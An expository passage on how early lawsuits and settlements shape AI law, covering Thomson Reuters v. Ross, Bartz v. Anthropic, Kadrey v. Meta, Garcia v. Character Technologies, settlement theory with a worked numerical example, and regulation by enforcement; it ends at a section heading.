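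Defenders of the common law also say that later courts can repair a bad rule, but Schauer doubts that they do so reliably. Precedent makes courts follow earlier decisions even when they disagree with them, so it protects mistakes. Courts also hear mostly about cases where a rule has worked badly. A rule that gives the right answer 99% of the time may look terrible to judges who see only the other 1%, and they may replace it with something worse.

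### The case for concrete disputes

People who write rules in the abstract also make mistakes. They have to guess how others will behave, and they overlook practical problems that become obvious when two parties argue about a real event. Partly for this reason, the US Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes. A court can also rule on one product and leave the others for later.

Schauer's article drew replies in the same journal. Jeffrey Rachlinski contrasted adjudication, which builds law "from the ground up, one dispute at a time", with legislation, which starts from general principles. Emily Sherwin (2006), in *Judges as Rulemakers*, found Schauer's account of the risks persuasive but thought his overall verdict might be too severe. Judges who work in the traditional way read earlier decisions before writing a new one, so they have more than one example in mind. That safeguard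 is weakest for a new technology, because there are few earlier decisions to read.

Legislators also respond to vivid cases. Schauer mentions Megan's Law, which Congress passed after the murder of a seven-year-old girl. He claims only that a legislature can write a rule without focusing on one dispute, which a court can almost never do.

### The first fourteen suits

In *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?*, Alicia Solow-Niederman (2024) applied both sides of this debate to fourteen private claims over generative AI filed in American courts by 1 October 2023, most of them about copyright. She treats these claims as a form of regulation because their outcomes will affect companies and users who took no part in the cases.

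She found examples of the traditional benefits. In *A.T. v. OpenAI*, a proposed class action over privacy, the plaintiff described what he had posted online, including his political views and technical advice based on his work as a project manager. Those details could help a judge decide whether collecting his posts for training injured him, a more manageable question than whether AI threatens privacy. Lawsuits can also uncover information that legislators need. When OpenAI tried to move the Walters defamation suit to federal court, the judge ordered it to name the members of its limited liability companies. OpenAI withdrew its request instead of answering, so the court didn't get the information, but the order showed how a court can demand facts that a company would prefer to keep private.

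Her example of a distorting fact comes from *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. The photo agency's complaint placed one of its football pictures beside an output from the image generator Stable Diffusion, in which a player's leg bends unnaturally, two players' arms blend together and a blurred Getty watermark appears. The picture's ugliness does not make it infringe copyright. The watermark matters mainly to Getty's trademark claim, and no other plaintiff in the group had made one. A judge might still react to these details and then announce a rule that also covers image generators whose outputs have no such flaws.

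Getty's parallel suit in London went to trial first and gave some reason for optimism. In November 2025 the High Court treated the trademark and copyright issues separately, finding limited trademark infringement in some images with watermarks and rejecting the remaining copyright claim. But this was an easy test, because Getty had dropped its main copyright claims, about training and outputs, during the trial.

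Solow-Niederman also worries about who sues, and where. Several complaints against OpenAI and Meta were nearly identical, and courts had begun to group them before a few judges in California and New York. Many of the plaintiffs were established authors and artists, whose work has an obvious market value. People with privacy complaints had more trouble getting courts to consider their claims. In *Doe v. GitHub*, a suit by programmers, the judge dismissed the privacy-based claims because the plaintiffs had not identified the sensitive information involved. If copyright suits reach judgment first, courts may get used to treating AI training as a question of payment for creative work, even though the models were also trained on posts by people who have nothing to sell.

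One of her proposals is more litigation. If the problem is that the early suits are a small and lopsided sample, suits by a wider variety of plaintiffs would give judges a better one.

### Two online services and an act of Congress

Judges had already had to work with few precedents in the early 1990s, when people first sued online services over their users' messages. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), CompuServe offered its subscribers *Rumorville*, a daily newsletter about broadcast journalism. One outside company managed the forum where it appeared, another wrote it, and CompuServe had no chance to read it before it went online. The owners of a competing newsletter sued CompuServe for libel. A federal judge in New York compared the service to a bookshop or news-stand, which is liable for a libel only if it knew or had reason to know about it. CompuServe neither knew nor had reason to know,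 so it won on summary judgment.

Four years later, a New York state judge applied similar categories to Prodigy, a service that advertised itself as suitable for families. Prodigy had rules of conduct, volunteers who enforced them and software that screened messages for offensive words. In 1994 an anonymous user of its financial bulletin board accused a brokerage, Stratton Oakmont, of fraud. (The firm's founders later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.) In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, the judge held that Prodigy had made itself a publisher by controlling what appeared on its boards, and was therefore as responsible for the message as a newspaper is for a letter it prints.

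Each ruling was reasonable on its own facts, but together they rewarded services for not reviewing what users posted. A service that removed some offensive messages became liable for every libel it missed, and Prodigy's users were posting about 60,000 messages a day. Neither judge was ruling on a future service with millions of users and no realistic way to read everything they wrote.

Neither ruling bound any other court, but Congress reacted to the second within nine months by passing Section 230. The law, which later protected Facebook in the *Force* case, bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher of what others post. It separately protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. In their report on the final bill, legislators named *Stratton Oakmont* as a decision they meant to overrule.

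This history supports Schauer up to a point, because two judges generalised from bookshops and newspapers to something that was neither. But Congress was also responding to one striking case, and an early case soon shaped how courts read its statute. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the first appeals court to interpret Section 230 held that it protects a service even after someone has complained that a post is false. Other courts followed that reading and came to apply the statute to products very different from the bulletin boards of 1995.

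### From the video recorder to Grokster

Copyright law was corrected more slowly, and this time the courts did it themselves. Universal and Disney sued Sony in 1976 over the Betamax video recorder, which let customers copy films and programmes from television. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the evidence showed that people mostly recorded a broadcast to watch it once at a more convenient time. Some programme owners, including sports leagues and the children's presenter Fred Rogers, did not mind.

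In 1984, the Court held by five votes to four that this kind of recording was fair use. It also held that selling copying equipment does not make the seller liable for customers' infringements if the product is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Sony had no further contact with its customers after selling them a recorder, so the justices did not have to consider a company that could watch its customers copying and stop them.

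Napster's service let people copy music from one another's computers, and its servers held an index showing where to find each song. In 2001 the Ninth Circuit held that the Sony rule did not protect a service that knew about specific infringing files and could block them. Programmers then designed file-sharing software that worked without a central index. Grokster and StreamCast distributed such programs, and in 2004 the Ninth Circuit ruled in their favour because they did not learn of specific infringements when they could prevent them.

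The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in 2005. The justices disagreed about how much protection the Sony rule should give, but left it in place. They held that anyone who distributes a product to promote infringement is liable for its users' infringement, even if the product also has lawful uses. The evidence against the companies was strong. They had tried to attract former Napster users, and neither had tried to filter out copyrighted files.

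The rule from Sony's video recorder case survived, but it protects fewer companies than it seemed to in 1984. Courts narrowed it when they met facts that were absent from that case, much as defenders of the common law would expect. This took 21 years, and in the meantime engineers mainly learned from the Napster ruling which feature to remove.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Thomson Reuters, which won the first federal appeal on AI training, owns Westlaw, a database of court decisions that lawyers pay to search. Its editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in each decision, and link them to the relevant passages. Ross Intelligence, founded by three computer science students from the University of Toronto, wanted to build a search engine that would answer a legal question in plain language with passages from court opinions.

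Ross already had about ten million opinions, which nobody owns, but it lacked examples to teach its program which passages answer which questions. It hired a contractor, LegalEase, which produced about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, which the writers graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions, and the "great" passage was usually the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross then trained its program on the memos.

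Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence in 2020. Ross closed its platform the following year, citing the cost of the lawsuit (Markus Brinsa, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, 2026). Matthew Sag observed in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025) that, by the time the trial court ruled, people were less interested in the parties than in what the dispute meant for generative AI, because Ross was bankrupt and its technology was so specialised.

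In 2023 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting temporarily in a lower court, left most of the case, including fair use, for a jury. In February 2025 he changed his mind and granted Thomson Reuters partial summary judgment. By then, an expert for Ross had identified 2,830 headnotes that closely matched questions in the memos but differed significantly from the underlying opinions. Bibas compared the texts himself and found that no reasonable juror could deny the copying of 2,243 of the headnotes.

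Judge Bibas also rejected fair use. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, he relied on the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, under which the first factor usually weighs against a commercial user whose purpose is very similar to that of the original. But that decision was already four months old when Bibas issued his earlier ruling, which sent fair use to a jury. He reached different conclusions about whether the question needed a trial, with the same precedent and essentially the same facts before him.

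Ross's lawyer argued to the Third Circuit that the case was about much more than legal research. He said the fair use ruling "brings into question the core technology of the AI revolution", according to the transcript of the argument (Third Circuit, 2026). He also relied on the same court's decision two months earlier in favour of UpCodes, an online research platform. Law360's *3rd Circuit* (2026) reported that the judges found UpCodes had probably made fair use of copyrighted building standards.

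In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the panel on 29 September 2026. The panel did not accept Ross's description of the case, calling it "no more than an ordinary copyright case", and upheld the ruling for Thomson Reuters.

The first issue was originality. Copyright protects a text only if its author made some creative choices, though a very small number is enough. Ross argued that the headnotes merely restated what judges had said. The court answered that the editors had to decide which legal points mattered and how to express them. It did not decide whether a headnote that repeats an opinion word for word would qualify, since none of the 2,243 headnotes was a verbatim copy.

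The court then considered the purpose of the copying. Ross's customers never saw a headnote, because the search engine showed them only passages from public opinions. The judges accepted that this made Ross's use slightly different from Westlaw's, but they looked at the product as a whole. As Brinsa explains, both companies used the headnotes to help researchers find law, so Ross's use was "minimally transformative, at best". Ross cited Google Books, in which an appeals court had allowed Google to scan whole libraries, but Google's search tool had a different purpose from the books and could lead readers to buy them. Ross also cited cases in which programmers had to copy software to make their own products compatible with it. Ross didn't need to copy the headnotes, because it could have written its questions from its ten million opinions, though more slowly.

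Ross did better on the second factor, because headnotes are largely factual. It said it had used only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, which bears on the third factor, the amount taken. That is about 22,000 headnotes, far more than the number in the judgment, and the court treated each one as a complete work. The fourth factor, market harm, favoured Thomson Reuters because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw. Ross had compared the two directly in its advertising, and some law firms had switched.

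These are unusually bad facts for a defendant. Ross copied from its direct competitor, had a free alternative and openly aimed to replace the original. According to the opinion, Ross also tried to get into Westlaw with an investor's credentials after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms. Ross told the appeals court that its copying had served scientific progress and access to justice, according to Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ* (2025), but its history left it badly placed to make that argument.

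Montgomery-Reeves marked the limits of the case by writing that Ross's system "was not a generative AI", meaning that it created no new expression. This is one of the remedies Schauer describes, since a court that states what is special about its facts leaves later courts more room. But she also gave a broader reason, that courts should judge training by the purpose of the resulting product, which applies whether the product writes text or finds it. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants in the pending AI cases to test its reach almost immediately.

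Advocacy groups disagreed about the ruling within days. Kevin Madigan (2026) wrote *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance, a group of authors who favour wide access to knowledge, took the opposite side. In its *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Dave Hansen wrote that the court had done "a disservice to fair use" and had misunderstood merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. There may be few ways to state a point of law accurately in a sentence or two, and a lawyer who strays far from the judge's words risks getting it wrong. The merger objection depends on the peculiar nature of headnotes, so it would be of little use to a company that had copied novels.

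### Bartz and Kadrey

The defendants in the two California rulings of June 2025 had built generative models and trained them on books. Both judges considered this training highly transformative. They disagreed about piracy and market harm, and the disagreement is easy to trace to the evidence in each case.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude. The company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries, and had later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and thrown the paper away. Judge William Alsup therefore had both lawful and unlawful copies to consider, and he ruled on them separately. Scanning the purchased books was fair use because each digital copy replaced a paper one, and training on books was fair use too. Keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use,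 even if Anthropic meant to use some of them for training. The claim over the pirated library was heading for a jury when the company agreed to settle for $1.5 billion.

The plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not allege that Claude had given any user an infringing copy of their books, and Alsup noted that the case would be different if they had. He dismissed the argument that the model would flood the market with competing books, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many writers.

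Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that comparison two days later in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors over Meta's Llama models. He reasoned that a teacher does not enable one person to produce countless competing works in a fraction of the usual time. He thought that this kind of indirect competition, which he called market dilution, would make unlicensed training unlawful in many cases. But he ruled for Meta on training. The authors had argued that Llama could reproduce parts of their books, but the evidence showed it would not produce more than about 50 words from any of them. They had also claimed lost licence fees for training, which Chhabria considered circular, because a copyright owner is entitled to such fees only if the training is not fair use. They had barely mentioned dilution and offered no meaningful evidence of it.

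Schauer mentions that a court might let the wrong side win to state the right rule, and Chhabria came close to doing so. He wrote that his decision established only that the plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments and had not built a record for the right one, not that Meta's training was lawful. He also stressed that it affected only the thirteen authors who sued, because the suit was not a class action. Later plaintiffs can read his opinion as advice on what evidence to collect. But his remarks on dilution were not necessary to the result, so they carry less weight even as persuasive authority.

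Meta had also taken books from pirate libraries, but Chhabria considered the downloading together with the training it served, whereas Alsup had treated it as a separate use. The judges may have differed partly because Meta had no parallel collection of purchased books to compare with the pirated ones. A developer that reads both opinions can't be sure whether piracy is an independent wrong or one circumstance among several.

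### Which early facts still matter

The Third Circuit's reasoning threatens developers most when their product does the same job as the material they copied. If Ross had used the headnotes to train a program for transcribing court hearings, no law firm would have cancelled Westlaw to buy it, and the court could not have said that the two products had the same purpose. Thomson Reuters would have been left mainly with a claim for lost licence fees. A music generator trained on recordings comes closer to doing the same job as its training material than a general chatbot, which answers legal questions along with millions of others.

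If Anthropic had bought all its books, Alsup would have had no claim to send to a jury. The pirate libraries explain the size of the settlement, but the ruling on them will restrict developers less over time, because new developers can avoid the problem by paying for their copies. The Kadrey ruling could go out of date even sooner. It depended on a lack of evidence about sales, and such evidence becomes easier to find as more AI-written books go on sale.

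Both California judges also assumed that users were not receiving copies of the plaintiffs' books. That assumption may not hold for every model or every kind of text. GEMA won in Munich largely because ChatGPT could repeat famous lyrics. In New York, the *Times* filed its complaint with about a hundred examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages from its articles. OpenAI says the newspaper obtained these examples with deliberately manipulative prompts.

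The suits against OpenAI and Microsoft that Judge Stein is handling in New York combine several of these facts. The plaintiffs include both authors and news organisations, and they complain about outputs as well as training and accuse OpenAI of using pirated books. As of early November 2026, he had not decided the defendants' motions for summary judgment. He is not bound by any of the three American training rulings, but he is bound by the Google Books decision because it came from the Second Circuit, the appeals court above him.

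In an *amicus* brief supporting the plaintiffs, the Copyright Alliance tells Stein that fair use depends on the facts of each case and accuses the defendants of extracting "categorical holdings where there are none" from earlier ones. It argues that OpenAI is wrong to rely on the two California rulings, that knowingly using pirated material should weigh heavily against fair use, and that the loss of licence fees is a real harm because developers already pay for training data. The Alliance also cites the Ross decision, though that case involved a very different product. Each side has reason to stress the specific facts of rulings it dislikes while relying on the general reasoning of those it prefers.

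The federal government's opinion has so far been another point of dispute between the parties. While the Ross appeal was pending, Ross pointed the court to a Justice Department statement on AI. Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support a fair use defence, as Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reported. The statement did not win Ross the appeal, and courts do not have to follow the department's views on copyright in disputes between private parties.

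If Stein rules on the motions, he will have a fuller record than either California judge had. That should make his rule fit today's generative AI companies better, but it may also make the ruling harder to apply to other cases. A judge who weighs copied articles, pirated books and lost licence fees together need not say which of them decided the case. Without that explanation, a developer with only one of those problems would have to guess how the ruling applies to it.

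## How settlements decide which questions reach judgment

Judge Stein will rule on the motions in New York only if the parties do not settle first. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) puts the American settlement rate at around two-thirds. A settlement ends a dispute without creating a precedent, so a party that can afford to settle has some control over which questions courts answer.

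### Repeat players and one-time litigants

The legal scholar Marc Galanter gave the classic account of this control in *Why the “Haves” Come Out Ahead* (1974). He defined a repeat player as a party that expects many similar disputes, has little at stake in any one of them, and has the resources to pursue its long-term interests. An insurance company is a typical example, while the injured driver who claims against it is a one-time litigant. Galanter treated repeat players and one-time litigants as ends of a scale, with most parties somewhere between them.

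Repeat players have practical advantages, such as experienced lawyers and standard contracts that they wrote themselves. They can also use lawsuits to shape the law for their future cases. A one-time litigant gains nothing from a good precedent and will usually give up the chance of one in exchange for a settlement payment. A repeat player may pay generously to settle a case that is likely to produce a bad rule and spend heavily on litigating one that is likely to produce a good rule. Galanter therefore expected precedent to favour repeat players, even if every judge is impartial.

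He took an example from Stewart Macaulay's research on American car dealers, who had gained a right to sue manufacturers for acting in bad faith. A manufacturer could afford to spend $40,000 of its lawyers' time on a case that it could have settled for $10,000. It settled with dealers who had good facts and fought those who had bad ones. The dealers mostly wanted money, so they accepted the settlements, and the cases that reached the courts favoured the manufacturers.

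Galanter presented all this as conjecture. He noted that few lawsuits involve disagreement about the rule, and that companies act through employees with their own worries. A manager may let a case go to trial because approving a large settlement would damage his career. In 1999, *A Classic at 25*, a commentary on Galanter's article, objected that nobody had yet shown that repeat playing matters in litigation.

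### Close cases and equal stakes

George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that cases reach trial because the two sides disagree about who will win, and that they disagree most often when the case is close.

Their model, as Klerman and Lee describe it, places every dispute on a line according to how badly the defendant behaved, with the legal standard as a point on that line. Both sides know the standard, but each makes some error in judging where the defendant falls. Suppose the plaintiff places the defendant exactly at the standard, which implies a 50% chance of winning. If the defendant's estimate is one standard deviation more favourable to itself, it will put the plaintiff's chance at 16%, a disagreement of 34 percentage points. Now suppose the defendant behaved much better, so that the plaintiff's estimate is two standard deviations on the defendant's side of the standard and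 the defendant's is three. They then put the plaintiff's chance at 2.2% and 0.1% respectively. The same difference in how they see the facts now produces a disagreement of only two points, so they have little reason to pay for a trial.

If both sides predict outcomes well, only the closest cases reach trial, and plaintiffs should win about half of them whatever the legal standard is. This assumes that the plaintiff would gain exactly what the defendant would lose. Priest and Klein expected a party with more at stake to win more than half. Galanter's repeat player has more at stake than a plaintiff with no later cases whenever the ruling will affect the repeat player's own later cases.

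### A worked example

Suppose a developer faces a claim for $20 million in damages. Fighting to a judgment that later courts will follow would cost the developer $5 million and the plaintiff $2 million. If the developer loses, it will pay another $100 million in later claims, but if it wins, the precedent will save it $50 million. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

Both sides think the plaintiff has a 70% chance. Fighting would then cost the developer, on average:

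0.7 × (20 + 100) − 0.3 × 50 + 5 = 84 − 15 + 5 = **74**

The plaintiff is a one-time litigant, for whom a trial is worth:

0.7 × 20 − 2 = **12**

Any payment between 12 and 74 leaves both better off than a trial would, so they settle, and the court never rules on a claim that would probably have succeeded.

If the plaintiff's chance is only 25%, the developer's sum becomes 30 − 37.5 + 5 = −2.5. The developer expects to gain 2.5 from a trial, even after paying its lawyers, because a win would help it later. The plaintiff would want at least 0.25 × 20 − 2 = 3 to settle, so the developer refuses and the court rules on the weak claim.

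The result changes if the plaintiff has the same stake in the precedent as the defendant, as an association of publishers might. At 70%, a trial is worth 84 − 15 − 2 = 67 to the plaintiff, so a settlement is still possible, but only between 67 and 74. At 25%, the plaintiff would expect to lose 9.5 by going to trial and would rather drop the claim.

| Plaintiff's chance | Plaintiff's stake in the precedent | Developer pays at most | Plaintiff accepts at least | Likely result |
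|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | None | 74 | 12 | Settlement |
| 25% | None | Nothing | 3 | Judgment |
| 70% | Same as developer's | 74 | 67 | Settlement at a high price |
| 25% | Same as developer's | Nothing | Nothing | Plaintiff drops the claim |

With a one-time plaintiff, the two sides can settle whenever the plaintiff's chance of winning is above about 29%. Below 10%, a trial costs the plaintiff more than it is worth. The courts therefore decide only claims with a chance between 10% and 29%, and the developer wins most of them. Someone who read only the judgments would conclude that the law strongly favours developers.

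The example assumes that both sides agree on the odds, know each other's stakes, care only about average results, and always settle when both can gain. If they disagree about the odds, higher stakes mean that a smaller disagreement can lead to trial. With only the damages of 20 at stake, the plaintiff must rate its chance of winning 35 percentage points higher than the developer does before a trial makes sense, since their combined costs are 7 and 7 ÷ 20 is 0.35. If both also care about the precedent, the difference between winning and losing is 170, and a disagreement of about four points is enough. Two repeat players should therefore find it harder to settle an important case than a repeat player and a one-time litigant would.

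The example also assumes that a settlement has no effect on later claims. But other claimants may hear about a large payment and ask for the same. If that would cost the developer another 30, the most it would pay at 70% falls from 74 to 44. This is still far more than the 12 a one-time plaintiff would accept, but the risk of further claims gives the developer a good reason to keep the terms confidential.

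Researchers have found strong evidence that tried cases are not a random sample of disputes, but the direction of the bias varies. Klerman and Lee cite a study by Studdert and Mello, who had experts review files from medical malpractice claims. About 10% of the claims that involved a medical error went to trial, against 23% of the others. Galanter would predict this, since a doctor's reputation gives the defence more to lose. Doctors may also know better than patients whether they made a mistake, and settle when they did. In thirteenth-century private prosecutions, however, juries found 82% of defendants guilty in cases the parties fought and 37% in cases they had tried to settle. Most studies have also failed to find that plaintiffs win half of all trials.

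### The Bartz settlement

Anthropic's settlement with the authors in *Bartz* is the largest known in an American copyright case, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case from Alsup, approved it on 20 July 2026. Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), Anthropic pays $1.5 billion for 482,460 listed books, or about $3,000 per book before fees and expenses, and must destroy its pirated copies of them. By April, copyright owners had claimed 91.3% of the books.

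The judge cut the class lawyers' fees from the requested $187.5 million to about $101.6 million. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) estimates that this leaves $3,127 for each claimed book, which authors will often have to split equally with their publishers. Two groups of lawyers appealed over fees in August, and a class member appealed over the settlement itself. Despite the appeals, the first payments, about 70% of each award, are expected to go out in the week of 23 November, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website.

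In return, the owners gave up their claims over what Anthropic had done with the listed books before 25 August 2025. They can still sue over model outputs and over anything Anthropic did later. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v Anthropic Settlement Gets Preliminary Approval* (2025) notes that the release is broader than the piracy claim that was heading for trial. The release also covers training, so the authors gave up their chance to appeal Alsup's ruling that training was fair use.

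The settlement also removed a question that Anthropic had wanted an appeals court to answer. Alsup had refused to treat the company's permanent library of pirated books as fair use. In July 2025, Anthropic asked him to let it appeal that ruling before the trial. IPWatchdog's *Anthropic Asks Judge Alsup’s Permission to File Interlocutory Appeal* (2025) reported its argument that the Ninth Circuit should give guidance first, because otherwise the trial "may need to be redone under a different legal framework". Anthropic separately petitioned the Ninth Circuit to review Alsup's decision to let the authors sue as a class.

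Alsup refused to pause the case in the *Order Denying Motion to Stay* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). He wrote that Anthropic was seeking a right to pirate any number of books and keep them forever, as long as it used some of them for training. He thought that many of the books had never been used for training, and that Anthropic had not said which ones had. An appeals court would need a trial record to decide the question properly. Later that month the parties agreed to settle, and the Ninth Circuit never ruled on the petition about the class, which was already fully briefed.

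Galanter's theory explains only part of this. Anthropic kept a favourable ruling on training and avoided an appellate decision on piracy, as a repeat player would want. But a company that was only trying to avoid a bad precedent would not have asked for an early appeal. The size of the claim probably mattered more. Anthropic would have owed between about $362 million, at the minimum of $750 per book, and about $72 billion, at the maximum for wilful infringement. The company told the Ninth Circuit that the class ruling put "inordinate pressure" on it to settle regardless of the merits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors’ Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025).

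Galanter's repeat player can take risks in a single case because it has little to lose in any one of them. He expected one-time litigants to be more cautious and to try to avoid the worst possible loss. The class action combined nearly half a million claims, which put Anthropic in the position of a one-time litigant. The company may have been willing to give up a good chance of a favourable precedent to avoid a small chance of ruin.

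An individual author who wanted a precedent could do little about the settlement. One class member asked the court to make the parties go to trial, but Martínez-Olguín answered that some members' preference for a trial does not prevent approval. She had to decide whether the deal was fair to the class, and that test did not include the public's interest in having the legal question answered. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) observes that the most substantial objections came from people outside the class, whom the court declined to hear.

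Members could still opt out and sue on their own. The court counted 350 valid, timely opt-outs covering 1,802 books, and Writer Beware reports that a hundred authors and publishers who opted out have filed joined lawsuits. One of these could bring the piracy question back to an appeals court. Anthropic would have much less to lose in such a case than in the class action, so it could more easily afford to fight.

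### The record labels and the music generators

In June 2024, Universal, Sony and Warner, the three largest record companies, sued the music generators Suno and Udio over training on their recordings. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies the following month. The deals included undisclosed payments and licences for new services. Udio agreed to build a service in which users can make music from licensed recordings but cannot take the results elsewhere, and Suno agreed to replace its existing models with licensed ones.

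These disputes are between repeat players, since a label has many other AI companies to deal with and a generator needs recordings from many owners. In the worked example, such parties may end up in court over a very small disagreement about the odds. A licence makes a settlement easier because it lets the two sides create a new product and divide the revenue. A court can award damages or order a service to stop, but it will not design that product for them. If the new service is worth 30 to the two sides together, the settlement range at 70% widens from 7 to 37, and they can disagree about the odds by almost 22 points and still make a deal.

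The deals took some of the strongest cases against AI training out of the courts. These cases were strong because a music generator competes directly with the recordings used to train it. But a defendant with several opponents has to settle with all of them to avoid a ruling. At the end of 2025, Universal and Sony were still suing Suno, and Sony was still suing Udio. Suno also lost to GEMA in Munich, despite having settled with Warner.

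### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024, after her fourteen-year-old son died by suicide. He had spent months talking to chatbots on the company's app, Character.AI. She also sued the company's founders and Google, which had hired them and licensed the company's technology.

Judge Anne Conway ruled on the motions to dismiss in May 2025. The defendants had argued that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot tells its users. Conway said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. She allowed Character Technologies to rely on its users' right to receive speech, so the company could raise the First Amendment argument again later.

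She also let the product liability claims go ahead. Under this branch of law, a manufacturer can be liable for a dangerous design even without proof that it was careless. It traditionally covers physical goods, and courts have been reluctant to apply it to ideas or words. Conway treated the app as a product where Garcia complained about its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not where she complained about ideas expressed in the conversations. Google also had to stay in the case, partly because Garcia had alleged that it supplied a component of the product. Conway dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

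In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms. No appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning on speech or product liability, so lawyers in later chatbot cases can cite her order only as persuasive authority.

Garcia had only one case, while the companies faced several and could expect more. But she cared more about the law than Galanter assumed a one-time litigant would. She had campaigned publicly for rules on chatbots and testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. A parent in her position can seek a general rule from legislators without spending years on a trial and an appeal. Galanter's prediction about precedents may therefore hold even when the plaintiff cares a great deal about what happens to other people.

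### Do settlements create the market that they compensate for?

Settlements can also affect the law without any ruling. Under the fourth fair use factor, a copyright owner may argue that unlicensed training deprives it of licence fees. The argument is stronger if other developers already pay them. But many of those developers may be paying because they do not know how a court would rule. If courts treat these payments as proof of a market, each developer that pays out of caution makes it harder for the next one to claim fair use, so more of them will pay. James Gibson, a law professor, described this process in 2007 and called it doctrinal feedback.

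Critics object, as Chhabria did in *Kadrey*, that the reasoning is circular. The worked example partly supports them. Even a developer that was certain to win and had no later cases to worry about would pay up to $5 million to avoid the cost of a trial, so a court could not infer from the payment whether the law required it.

American appeals courts have dealt with this problem for decades. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the Second Circuit considered a case against an oil company whose scientists photocopied journal articles for their files. Publishers had set up a clearing house that sold permission for such copies. The judges acknowledged that counting lost fees risked circular reasoning, since an owner can always say it would have liked a fee. They decided to count lost fees only in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". The clearing house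 showed that such a market existed, and Texaco lost.

The same court set a limit in *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006). A publisher had failed to agree on a fee with the owner of old concert posters, but reproduced them anyway, at a small size, in an illustrated history of the Grateful Dead. It had paid other owners for similar pictures. The court held that these payments did not count against the publisher, because its use was transformative and owners are not entitled to control a market for transformative uses merely by offering licences.

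Judges in the AI cases have disagreed about how this applies to training. Alsup and Chhabria, who considered the training transformative, refused to count lost licence fees for training. Bibas, who found no transformative purpose in the Ross case, counted harm to a potential market for AI training data. The US Copyright Office's May 2025 report on AI training advised that unlicensed training should count against a developer where licences are available, but recognised that some kinds of work may have no workable licensing market to harm.

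The terms of a settlement also affect how much it can prove. The *Bartz* settlement is weak evidence of a market for training licences, although Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval* called it a potential benchmark for other companies. The payment gave Anthropic no right to use the books in future, and the company stated in the agreement that it had not used any part of the two pirated collections to train any commercially released model. The $3,000 price therefore mainly reflects the risk of a trial over piracy. Federal rules of evidence also restrict the use of a settlement to prove the validity or value of a disputed claim.

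The record labels' deals are better evidence because they license future use, though the labels negotiated them during lawsuits. An agreement signed without the threat of a lawsuit would be stronger evidence. In 2024, for example, HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 per book for a three-year training licence to an AI company, although the AI company may have been paying partly for protection against a future claim.

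Both Second Circuit decisions bind Stein in the OpenAI litigation. If he finds that the training was transformative, *Bill Graham Archives* gives OpenAI a strong argument that its deals with other publishers should not count against it. If he finds that it was not, the plaintiffs can use *Texaco* to argue that those deals are evidence of the market they have lost.

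## Making rules through enforcement actions

Private parties often settle to keep a court from ruling on a legal question, while a government agency may settle to show a whole industry what it expects. The agency's consent orders bind only the companies that sign them, but lawyers for other companies study them because the agency could use the same reasoning against their clients.

Regulation by enforcement means setting new standards of conduct through individual actions instead of published general rules. Ordinary enforcement applies a settled rule. If the FTC sues a company for advertising a translation app as 99% accurate when its own tests show 60%, it is applying a rule that every advertiser knows. Suppose instead that the company never mentioned accuracy, and the FTC sues it for selling the app to hospitals without a warning, which no published rule or earlier case requires. If the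 company settles and agrees to add a warning, other developers will learn of the duty from the settlement order.

The boundary between enforcing existing law and making new rules is blurry, because applying an old law to new facts always adds something to the law. One practical test is whether a competent lawyer could have told the company in advance that it was breaking the law.

Agencies can often choose between bringing test cases and writing a rule. *Regulation by Enforcement* (Brummer, Yadav and Zaring, 2024) gives the example of companies that warned favoured analysts of bad results before telling the public. It was unclear whether this counted as insider trading. The SEC considered bringing a series of test cases to find out, but instead invited public comment and wrote a rule, known as Regulation FD.

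### SEC v. Chenery

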